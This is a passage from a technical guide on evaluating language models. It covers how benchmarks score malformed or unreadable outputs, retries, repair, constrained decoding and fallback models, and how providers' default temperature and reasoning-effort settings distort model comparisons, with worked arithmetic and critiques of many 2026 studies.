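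The original model leads by 2.1 points in the first row and trails by 33.6 in the last. In the middle row, which compares the models on the same claims, its lead is small enough to be due to chance. But those 469 claims are the ones for which the original model gave readable answers, and they may not represent the other 281. Aarnes and Setty seem right to conclude that training improved coverage on this set and that the evidence doesn't show a difference in accuracy.

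A simple program that always gives a valid answer can help show whether exclusion has made a test easier. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer survey questions as a person with a given age, sex, education and other traits would. They compared each model with a lookup table of the most common answer among similar people, scored on the same questions as that model. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time in most comparisons, but 40.4% of the time in the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a prompt that asked for probabilities, where Haiku gave more invalid replies than usual. The questions to which Haiku gave valid replies may therefore have been slightly easier, although such a small difference could be chance.

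With the same prompt, 85% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B were invalid, leaving 440 valid ones. Chen and colleagues call this result "effectively unusable", but their table still includes it. Llama scores 0.376 on their index of how far a model exaggerates the link between people's backgrounds and their opinions, while no other result in the table exceeds 0.136. Llama's score is based on one pairing of a question with a background characteristic, compared with 24 to 32 for the other models.

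### The argument for exclusion

The usual argument for excluding malformed outputs is that a test of knowledge should measure a model's knowledge regardless of answer format, and a malformed output provides no information about that knowledge.

Whether format errors should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. They matter to a company whose software reads the replies, but a researcher who wants to know how much chemistry a model has learned can reasonably ignore them.

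The second premise isn't always true, because a malformed output may contain a clear answer that the parser missed. One of Aarnes and Setty's prompts included short examples with written reasoning, and the model often imitated them by putting explanations around its JSON answer. The strict parser rejected 3,599 of 6,175 replies. A more lenient parser found a valid answer in 96.8% of the rejected replies, and overall accuracy rose from 85.68% to 90.17%.

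These figures imply that about 93% of the recovered answers were correct, compared with 86% of those the strict parser accepted. Excluding the rejected replies therefore underestimated the model's accuracy, and marking them wrong would have given it a score of about 36%. But on true claims that the researchers had reworded without making them false, accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50% with the recovered answers included. The rejected replies were more accurate than the accepted ones on some kinds of claim and less accurate on others, and an evaluator couldn't have known this without reading them.

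Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. An evaluator with no information about the missing answers should report a range of possible accuracies. Dropping those questions amounts to assuming that the model's accuracy on them equals its accuracy on the questions with readable answers, which the premises don't support.

The malformed outputs are faults of the model, which is a reason to count them rather than exclude them, because finding such faults is part of the test's purpose. Network errors should be left out, but the evaluator has already dealt with those by repeating the requests.

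Exclusion is easier to defend when it makes the evaluator's own claim harder to prove. In most of Aarnes and Setty's experiments, nearly all the unreadable replies came from models they hadn't trained. Excluding those replies raised the scores their trained models had to beat. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares parsing a model's written ratings of the emotions in a picture of a face with reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". The researchers argue that parsing underestimates the models, and they exclude unreadable written replies, which favours parsing.

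That study excludes only whole replies. If the parser can read a reply but finds only three emotions in it, the researchers score the other 37 as zero. A reply with most of its ratings missing can therefore lower the score, even though a completely unreadable reply is left out of it.

### When the choice makes little difference

The most practical defence of exclusion is that the choice of rule hardly matters when few replies are malformed. The distance between the bounds equals the malformed share, so if 1% of replies are malformed, the choice can't change a model's score by more than one point. A lead in strict accuracy holds under every rule if it is larger than the malformed share of the model that is behind. Model A's lead isn't guaranteed to hold, because it is only 2 points and 15% of model B's replies were malformed.

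In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that excluding unreadable replies instead of marking them wrong had a negligible effect. They gave four open models the text of 38,377 scanned documents, such as letters and invoices, and asked them to sort each into one of 16 categories. They tried three zero-shot prompts and marked unreadable replies wrong. They then repeated every comparison between prompts after removing, for each model, the documents for which it had given an unreadable reply to at least one prompt. This removed 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b, 278 for Llama 4 Maverick, 876 for Qwen 3 32B and 2,771 for Mistral 7B.

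None of the 12 comparisons changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. The largest change was for Mistral, where the third prompt's lead over the second grew from 0.51 to 1.20 points. Mistral's accuracy rose by about 3 points under each prompt, so most of the increase cancelled out in comparisons between prompts. It doesn't cancel out in comparisons between models, but Mistral was too far behind for the increase to change the order. With the first prompt, Mistral scored 57.0% and gpt-oss-20b scored 64.6%. At most 7.2% of Mistral's replies were unreadable, so it would have stayed behind even if all of those had been correct.

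The choice can still affect the results when the average failure rate is low. In the Bazi test, only 2% of all replies were malformed, but Kimi and Qwen produced 273 of the 306, and less than a point separated those two models and GLM at the top of the ranking. Evaluators need to compare each model's failure rate with the size of the difference the test is meant to detect.

Failure rates can also be high, even for recent models. *WorldPhy* (2026) asks models to judge physical plausibility in robotics, and each reply must cover seven dimensions. Over three runs of 200 replies, the parser could read all the replies from Qwen3.6-27B, 74.67% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and only 12.83% of those from Qwen3.8-27B. The bounds are therefore about 25 points apart for Opus and 87 points apart for Qwen3.8. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*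 (2025), a test of how well eight models read charts, the share of valid replies ranged from 32% to 83%. The researchers ran their later analyses under both rules to make sure the conclusions didn't depend on the choice.

A measure can score some malformed outputs as wrong and in effect exclude others. *WorldPhy* marks every unreadable reply wrong when it calculates accuracy, but it also reports F1, which depends on how well the model finds the cases that people labelled 1. An unreadable reply lowers F1 if the human label was 1, but if the label was 0 it leaves F1 unchanged, just as a correct answer would.

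Suppose there are 100 cases with each label, and a model gives readable replies to half the cases in each group, all of them correct. Its strict accuracy is 50% and its valid-only accuracy is 100%. Its F1 is 2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 50), or 67%.

### Failed requests and "I don't know"

The case for excluding API errors is much stronger, because their cause is usually outside the model, such as an overloaded server. In most evaluations, these failures are the closest thing to data missing completely at random. They aren't always random, though, because requests that need long answers are more likely to time out. Evaluators should therefore check whether the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Few errors remain in most studies, because evaluators retry the failed requests.

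Li and Huang exclude transport errors and mark empty replies wrong, but the two can be hard to distinguish. They called the two DeepSeek models directly and got no malformed outputs from either. All 306 came from the four models they reached at least partly through intermediary services. They also describe the scores that exclude malformed outputs as conditional on "successful gateway completion". Some of the empty replies may therefore have been delivery failures unrelated to the model. The intermediaries can't fully explain the malformed outputs, since GLM was one of those four models and had only six.

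A reply of "I don't know" differs from a malformed output because the user can read it and act on it. Excluding such replies would let a model score 100% by answering ten questions correctly and replying "I don't know" to the rest. Marking them wrong rewards guessing, since a guess can only help the score. An evaluator should therefore count them separately and decide in advance how much "I don't know" is worth compared with a wrong answer.

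Larson and Leach tested models on 2,909 documents that fit none of the 16 categories. The models could reply "none of the above", which was always the right answer. The researchers also gave credit when a model made up its own label, such as "legal_document", because such a label rejected the listed categories. They treated replies that named two listed categories without choosing one as unreadable, and counted unreadable replies as failures to reject the document.

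With the third prompt, Mistral 7B rejected 20.1% of the documents, and another 7.5% of its replies were unreadable. Even if every unreadable reply had been an attempt to reject the document, its rejection rate would have been 27.6%, far below the 59.0% and 64.2% of the two best models. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 8.0%, and no more than four of its replies to any prompt were unreadable. Formatting therefore can't explain its low score. It put nearly all the documents into categories where they didn't belong.

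## Retries, repairs and enforced output formats

Strict and valid-only accuracy are two ways of scoring malformed outputs, but evaluators can also try to eliminate these outputs before scoring. They can ask again, have a model correct the faulty reply, pass the question to another model, or prevent the model from producing invalid text. The table shows whether "single call, no retries" would still accurately describe the result for each method.

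| Procedure | What happens | Is it still "single call, no retries"? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport retry | The evaluator repeats a request that failed and left no reply | Single call, yes, since each question has one reply, but the study should mention the repeats |
| Content retry | The evaluator repeats a request because the reply was malformed or otherwise unwanted | No |
| Repair | The evaluator shows a model the faulty reply and asks for a corrected version | No, some questions get two calls |
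| Fallback | A second model answers when the first declines | No, and some of the answers come from a different model |
| Constrained decoding | The model can choose only tokens that fit the required format | Yes, but the study should say that it enforced the format |

Running a more lenient parser over stored replies is none of these, because no model generates anything new.

Even a transport retry can occasionally give a model a second attempt at a question. If a request times out because the reply was very long, the model had already begun an answer, and the retry may produce a shorter one. An evaluator with a short time limit therefore unintentionally favours brief replies.

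### The arithmetic of content retries

Suppose each attempt at a question gives a readable reply with probability v. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − v)^k, so the chance of getting a readable reply is

1 − (1 − v)^k

With v = 0.8, up to three attempts give a valid output with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. This takes an average of 1.24 calls per question, since most questions need just one.

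If a is the share of a question's readable replies that are correct, the question's expected score is a × (1 − (1 − v)^k), which approaches a as k grows. In the preceding section's two-question example, the easy question has v = 1 and a = 0.9, and the hard one has v = 0.5 and a = 0.2.

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Strict accuracy | Valid-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
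| 2 | 87.5% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Retries raise strict accuracy and lower valid-only accuracy until both equal 0.55, because every question eventually gets one readable answer and the easy question no longer gets extra weight. This is still higher than the 0.50 that a user who asks each question once can expect.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that v stays constant. This fails when decoding is nearly deterministic, as it often is at temperature zero, because the model tends to repeat the rejected reply. If 80% of questions always give a readable reply and 20% never do, three attempts leave coverage at 80% rather than the 99.2% the formula gives. If 60% of questions are always readable and the other 40% are readable half the time, the average is still 0.8, but three attempts raise coverage to only 95%. Using the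 average v in the formula overestimates coverage whenever v differs between questions.

An evaluator can raise the temperature for the second attempt, which makes a different reply more likely. The model then answers the retried questions at a higher temperature than the rest.

### Retries that depend on the answer

A retry triggered by a wrong answer has a much larger effect. If the evaluator checks each reply against the answer key and asks again until a reply is correct, up to k attempts in total, the score becomes pass@k. On the hard question, a single call gives a readable and correct reply with probability 0.1, so three attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The average for the two questions is 0.64, compared with 0.54 when the evaluator allows three attempts but stops at the first readable reply.

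Few evaluators would deliberately retry only wrong answers, but a strict validity check can have some of the same effect. Suppose a script rejects any car speed above 300 km/h as invalid and queries the model again. Every reply it rejects is wrong, so the model gets another chance only after a mistake. A check of the format alone doesn't have this problem, although it can still favour one kind of answer if models format that kind correctly more often.

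### How studies have reported their retries

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models tables of data from small systems of yes-or-no variables and asks for the logical rules that produced the data. A program then runs the rules to check whether they reproduce the data. Batzoglou kept one reply for each model and problem. Reruns used the same prompt and settings and stopped once the stored reply was valid, but the final records don't include a consistent count of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have validity rates between 95% and 100% on the three main tests, but Batzoglou warns that such figures "are not one-call compliance rates".

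The decision to rerun never depended on the scores, so the procedure isn't pass@k, and any reply that stayed invalid scored zero. The missing retry counts matter more when scores are close. When the prompt included the order in which the variables affect one another, Opus reproduced all the data it had been shown on 64.0% of problems and GPT-5.4 on 61.2%. A small difference in retries could account for that gap. When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 led by 62.8% to 41.6%. About a third of GPT-5.4's first replies would have to have been invalid to erase that lead, assuming Opus needed no retries and GPT-5.4's valid replies were equally accurate on first and later attempts.

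Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, combined retries with exclusion. They asked ten models to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials by answering 22 questions for each of 626 assessments and then drawing conclusions from the answers. If a reply wasn't valid JSON or contained an answer code other than the six permitted, their program sent the request again. They excluded replies that remained unreadable, leaving between 554 and 626 assessments per model.

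Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest but had the fewest readable assessments, 554 of 626. It was consistent with the experts' rules from start to finish on 250 of those (45.13%), and Gemini 3 Flash on 240 of its 625 (38.40%). If unreadable assessments count as failures, the scores are 39.9% and 38.3%, and the lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro stays ahead however the unreadable assessments are scored, because Flash had only one, but a difference of ten assessments may well be chance.

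Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which may be why retries didn't recover the 72 missing assessments. Their argument that formatting doesn't explain the scores near zero is better supported, because Llama 3.3 70B gave readable replies for all 626 assessments and was fully consistent on none.

A third study, *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), had six models count the language errors in 123 passages under five prompts, and describes its retry policy only as "a keep-last-success rule for retries". If retries happen only after failures, the last success is the only success, and the rule changes nothing. If someone reruns a batch that already contains successful replies, the new successes replace the old ones, which is also harmless on average as long as the decision to rerun doesn't depend on the results.

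Yang does not say whether "success" meant that a reply had arrived or that the parser could read it. It probably meant that a reply had arrived, because between two and six of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 123 replies to each prompt had no readable count, and Yang scored those as zero. If so, these were transport retries.

### Repairing a faulty reply

A content retry discards the first reply and asks the model for a new one, while a repair keeps the reply and asks a model to reformat it. If the repairing model copies the answer faithfully, the result is as accurate as the first reply, because the repair doesn't give the model another chance to answer correctly.

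In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku reformat faulty replies from the two models with the most parsing errors, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku itself. In the worst cases, the parser had failed on 60% of Claude's JSON replies to GSM8K arithmetic problems and 87% of its YAML replies to medical diagnosis questions. Scores in both formats improved after the reformatting.

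When a second model repairs Llama's outputs, the score reflects both models. This matters little if the second model only adds a missing bracket. But if a reply was cut off before the answer, the second model has nothing to copy, and a capable one that sees the question may solve it instead. Withholding the question reduces this risk, as does instructing the second model to report when a reply contains no answer.

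### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. The evaluator supplies a schema that specifies the fields a reply must have and the type of value each allows. Before every token, a program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add to 1. The model then samples as usual.

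Enforcing the format during generation isn't equivalent to retrying until the reply is valid. Suppose the schema requires a car's speed as a bare number in kilometres per hour, and the answer is 62. The model starts with "62" half the time and with "17", roughly the same speed in metres per second, the other half. It then adds a forbidden unit 10% of the time after "62" and 90% of the time after "17", and otherwise stops.

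- **One unconstrained call** is valid and correct with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.
- **Retrying until valid** keeps 62 nine times as often as 17, so it gives the correct answer 90% of the time.
- **Constrained decoding** blocks the units but doesn't change how often the model starts with each number, so it gives the correct answer 50% of the time.

The constraint has turned "17 metres per second", which a person would accept, into a plain 17, which is readable but wrong. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call this kind of masking myopic because the program blocks each bad token as it comes up without considering where the remaining choices lead.

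Still, the constraint raises the probability of the correct answer from 45% to 50%, and Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that it never lowers that probability. Let Z be the total probability of the allowed tokens at a given step. The constraint divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of the Zs for the steps that generate it, which here gives 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall.

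The proof requires that the correct answer fit the schema and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer be the same with and without the constraint. It therefore doesn't cover schemas that also constrain the reasoning, the most debated case.

### What enforcement fixes

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of replies fitted the schema, depending on the model. With either of two constrained-decoding programs, every reply did.

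Chavan scored the content separately. On one task, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. Constraints raised their content score from 0 to 1. Another task required two actions, a web search and an e-mail, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced only the search. The schema allowed a list with one action, so the constrained reply was valid but still lacked the e-mail.

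On the same task, one of the constrained-decoding programs got Llama 3.2 1B to produce both actions and earn a full score, but the body of the e-mail was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". The scoring program checked only that the required fields were present, not whether the e-mail was usable.

With one reply per task, each task is worth 7 points, so small differences between these models mean little. Qwen3-0.6B's best content score was 0.943, the lowest of the five, and the shortfall came entirely from the incomplete search task. The examples are better evidence than the averages, and they show that a constraint can correct the form of an answer but can't supply an action or message that the model failed to produce.

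### The dispute over reasoning

Tam and colleagues started a long argument by reporting that format restrictions damage reasoning. They compared free text with replies in JSON, XML and YAML. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in free text and 87.0% when asked for JSON without specified fields. When the prompt specified a schema, its average fell to 23.4%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 49.3% and Llama 3 8B's to 48.9%.

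The paper argues that parsing errors were not the main cause of the lower scores. This is true for GPT-3.5, which had a parsing error rate of 0.13% on this task, but the published rates for the other two models were much higher. Llama lost 26 points relative to free text and had a parsing error rate of 23%, while Claude lost 63 points and had a rate of 60%. If the error rates come from the same prompts as the scores, unreadable replies could explain most of both losses.

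On a task in the same study that requires joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 did much worse in JSON mode, a provider setting that makes replies valid JSON. This happened because every JSON-mode reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model had to answer before doing any reasoning, so the experiment removed the chain of thought along with the free format.

On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or outperformed free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces mistakes in choosing among them.

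Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, replied sharply in *Say What You Mean*. He points out that the prompts for free text and for JSON were different. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't specify one, or mention JSON or the fields. The researchers had also used a second model to extract answers from free text. On one set of stored outputs from Llama 3 8B, that model found correct answers in 57%, compared with 35% for a strict pattern.

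Kurt reran three tasks with the same model and better prompts:

| Task | Free text | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last letters | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Kurt concludes that constraints improve performance. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the last-letter test has only 150 questions, so a gain of 4 points means six more correct answers. The results are good evidence that constraints need not cause the large losses first reported, but weak evidence that they help. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply "very compelling" but still concluded that some harm was possible.

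Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, which earlier experiments had mixed. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats. Accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it from the prompt alone. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from asking for the format.

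Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 percentage points, because the model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint.

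Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt stayed the same. On the last-letter task, constraining only the final plain-text answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%.

Much of the disagreement between these two studies probably comes from the marking. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the parser can't extract it, so enforcement can raise the score just by making replies readable. Lee and colleagues also looked for answers in badly formatted replies, which left few for enforcement to recover. In their experiment, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered the score by 1.6 points. If valid and invalid replies were equally accurate, strict marking would have given roughly 32% without enforcement and 51% with it, a gain of about 19 points.

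Some of the gains in Nguyen and colleagues' study also come from information in the schema. The schema restricted last-letter answers to four letters and mathematics competition answers to whole numbers from 0 to 999. These restrictions helped more consistently than the format alone, by as much as 17.4%. They are legitimate in a product, but they rule out some wrong answers, much as the speed check does, and a model tested without them doesn't get that help.

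### Enforcing a format in an evaluation

Enforcing the output format is useful because it nearly eliminates malformed outputs with a single call. Models are then scored on almost the same questions, and the evaluator no longer has to choose between strict and valid-only accuracy. Replies can still reach the output limit before the closing bracket, which may be why Lee and colleagues' figure was only 92.2%.

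One argument against enforcing a format is that it hides failures. A model that can't follow a format instruction looks as reliable as one that can, and a model that would have declined or replied "I don't know" must pick an option unless the schema includes one for that purpose. Enforcement is also difficult to apply equally across models. Lee and colleagues could enforce all four formats on OpenAI's models but only JSON on the other commercial ones. The available methods also change between model versions. Forcing a model to use a particular tool is a common way to get structured replies, but Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request does this, and Anthropic directs developers to its structured-output features instead.

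The damage to reasoning is the easiest objection to address, because the model can reason freely before the constraint begins. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls, one to answer and one to reformat, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does it in one call by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the constraint applies. This seems the best way to enforce a format in a single-call test of knowledge or reasoning. A test of how well a model follows instructions should not enforce the format.

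### Fallback to another model

Constrained decoding can't recover an answer when a safety classifier declines the request. Anthropic offers a fallback, currently in beta, that passes a declined request to another Claude model on the server. The evaluator can name the second model in the request or let Anthropic choose one to suit the type of refusal. The evaluator's program still sends one request and receives one reply, although two models may have processed it.

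Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 biology questions and gets 720 of the other 900 right. Its strict accuracy is 72% and its valid-only accuracy is 80%. If a fallback model answers 60 of the 100 declined questions correctly, their combined accuracy is 78%. That figure describes the pair of models, so publishing it under the first model's name would be misleading.

The fallback is off by default on the API, so an evaluator who doesn't turn it on gets refusals. In Anthropic's own apps, its Fable models fall back automatically. Testing without the fallback therefore measures the model itself, but turning it on may come closer to what app users experience.

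Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has an option to turn the fallback on. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each reply, so an evaluator can report the two models' results separately. The option works only on Anthropic's API, and Inspect ignores it with a warning on other cloud services and for requests sent in batches. The same script can therefore test two models in one setup and only one in another. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so its users have to program their own.

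Even with the fallback on, the server sometimes skips it, for example when the second model has reached its rate limit. The server then returns a refusal with the name of a model to try directly. A declined question may therefore go unanswered because the second model has recently received too many requests.

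## Default decoding settings of hosted models

The provider fills in every setting that a request omits. A study run "at default settings" therefore used specific values for temperature, reasoning effort and other settings, even if the researchers did not know them.

### What the defaults cover

Besides temperature, many providers use top-p, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. It adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches at least p, then scales their probabilities to sum to 100%. In the earlier example, the letters B, C and A had probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1. With top-p at 0.9, B and C together reach 91%, so A is discarded and B's probability rises to 73%. With top-p at 0.5, only B remains, and the model answers B every time, as it would at temperature zero. A similar setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

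Reasoning effort and the output limit also have defaults, and hosts may set a maximum output that no request can exceed. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems through the gateway OpenRouter. In a pilot with a limit of 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit on three of six calls because its hidden reasoning counted toward it. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent sometimes returned more than 20,000 tokens and still finished, because its reasoning didn't count. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000, but one host of DeepSeek R1 still stopped every reply at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000.

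The same token limit can also hold different amounts of text for different models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. A limit copied from the older model therefore holds about 23% less text.

The model may receive text that the evaluator didn't write. Chat apps usually add their own system prompt, and API requests that use a provider's tools include the provider's descriptions of those tools. In June 2026, Anthropic released a version of its code-running tool whose description includes the 90-second time limit, so that Claude can plan around it. Two evaluators who use the same prompt but different versions of the tool therefore give the model different information.

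Some of these values are defaults that the evaluator could have changed, while others are fixed by the provider. A team repeating a test that used a default can look up its value and request it explicitly, even if the provider has since changed the default. If the value was fixed, the team has to use whatever value the provider has set at the time.

### Vendor rules in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all stopped evaluators from choosing the temperature on many of their newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer "none", so evaluators can't set its temperature, even to the 0.6 that Artificial Analysis usually uses for reasoning models.

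Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says that future generations will return an error if a request sets these parameters. The change also applies to all later Gemini releases, probably including Gemini-3.8-flash, the model that answered the questions about sound recordings. Wei and colleagues set its temperature to 0 and got replies rather than errors, so the setting probably had no effect.

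Anthropic began rejecting non-default values of the same three settings with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It applied the rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In August it removed the three settings from the message functions of its Python library, and in October it warned that non-default values can also cause requests to Haiku 5.5 to fail.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Effort if the request omits it |
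|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Supported only with reasoning turned off | Medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Minimal |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Error for any non-default value | High |

When a hosted model doesn't support a temperature setting, returning an error is more useful to an evaluator than ignoring the setting. The error stops the experiment until someone removes the setting. If the provider ignores the setting, the experiment runs normally, and the researchers may report a temperature of zero that the model never used.

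### Comparisons that depend on an omitted setting

If an evaluator sends the same questions to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 without specifying the effort, Opus 5 runs at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, according to Anthropic. A lower score for Opus 5.5 may therefore be due to less reasoning, while a higher score may understate the improvement.

Requesting medium effort for both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only partly equalizes how much they reason. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at the two highest levels. An evaluator could compare the models at equal cost or test each at several effort levels. Anthropic recommends setting the effort explicitly and retesting the levels after changing models.

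Defaults can also change for people who already use a product. Anthropic set the default effort level for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to "xhigh", one step below the maximum, and automatically moved existing users to it unless they had chosen a level themselves (*Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*). The default for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was "high".

Akimitsu's experiment shows how much a comparison across companies can depend on defaults. The requests didn't specify a reasoning setting. Of the 38 models, 17 reasoned by default, 16 could reason but didn't, and five had no reasoning mode. On the problems in their original form, the three groups averaged 66.5%, 54.9% and 44.3%. The scores measure the models as their makers deliver them, which was Akimitsu's aim. They are poor evidence that the second group is less capable than the first, because some of the 11.6-point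 gap may come from reasoning being off by default in the second group.

Trying to equalize settings can cause an even larger distortion. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, gave three models a 21-question physics test on relative motion, with drawings, and asked each question 30 times. They wanted a temperature of 0.7 for all three, to match earlier studies. The temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could be set only with reasoning turned off, so they turned it off, while the Gemini models ran at their default reasoning level, which was high.

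| Model and reasoning effort | Temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 0.7 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | Not adjustable | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high | Not adjustable | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 0.7 | 88.6% |

GPT-5.2 scored 15.3 points below Gemini 3 Pro when both ran at the same temperature, but only about 3 points below with reasoning on and the temperature left at its default. Tufino and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal reasoning probably explains much of the gap, and they ran the extra tests to check. They were mainly interested in the kinds of error the models made, but a reader who saw only the first comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well the two models do physics.

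### Gateways that drop settings

A gateway such as OpenRouter can also drop settings. If a request for Claude Opus 4.7 includes temperature, top-p or top-k, OpenRouter removes the setting and the request succeeds, whereas Anthropic's own API would reject any non-default value. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same policy for the next Sonnet model.

API services can also ignore or change the reasoning settings a user requests. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its "reasoning.effort" setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A researcher who used it in May to compare low and high effort on one of these models would have run the same configuration twice. Similar scores might then have led the researcher to conclude that effort doesn't matter, although the experiment hadn't tested it. OpenRouter also lowers "xhigh" requests to "high" on older Claude models that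 don't have an "xhigh" level.

The study's protocol set the temperature to zero for all calls, and Akimitsu checked whether the setting took effect, which few evaluators do. In June 2026, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5 and got an ordinary six-token answer and no error. A short answer might look ordinary even at 1.5, but OpenAI's own API rejects such a request, so OpenRouter must have removed the setting. The study's temperature of zero therefore never applied to OpenAI's reasoning models. It didn't apply to DeepSeek R1 either, because DeepSeek accepts the setting but ignores it.

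The study's main result is that accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points when Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Each model answered both versions of each problem under the same settings, so the missing temperature setting can't easily explain the drop.

A second finding is less certain. Akimitsu asked every question five times and measured how often the final answer changed. The irrelevant passage made reasoning models' answers slightly less stable and other models' answers slightly more stable. Akimitsu attributes the difference to reasoning, on the grounds that it keeps a model from settling on one wrong answer. But the models without a reasoning mode actually ran at temperature zero, while at least some of the reasoning models ran at their makers' defaults. A model sampling at a higher temperature has more opportunity to change its answer when a problem becomes confusing,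 so the settings could explain part of the difference.

### How lowering the temperature changes a score

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make a score less noisy. Miller argues that this can bias the score or increase the variance that remains after repeated calls, and gives two examples, both using true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token.

In the first case, the chance p of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the average score is 50%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so a question scores 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below it. The average is still 50%, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the variance within questions falls from 1/6 to zero.

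In the second example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score at temperature 1 is 66.7%. Three-quarters of that range lies above 0.5, so the same model scores 75% at temperature zero, which is 8.3 points higher. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The table applies the earlier formula for the standard error to 200 such questions. The errors are in percentage points.

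| | First example, temperature 1 | First example, temperature 0 | Second example, temperature 1 | Second example, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Error with one call per question | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Error with unlimited calls | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The argument about variance is weak for a single-call test. The error is the same at both temperatures in the first example and slightly smaller at temperature zero in the second. Temperature zero is worse only when an evaluator asks each question several times, because repeated calls reduce the error at temperature 1 but return the same answers at temperature zero.

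The bias, however, also affects single calls. For one-token answers, temperature zero gives the same result as a majority vote with unlimited votes at temperature 1. A score at temperature zero is therefore a poor estimate of how often one ordinary call would be right, for the same reason that a voted score is. If a company's product runs at temperature zero, the 75% is the correct figure, and Miller makes an exception for people who want to study the model at that temperature.

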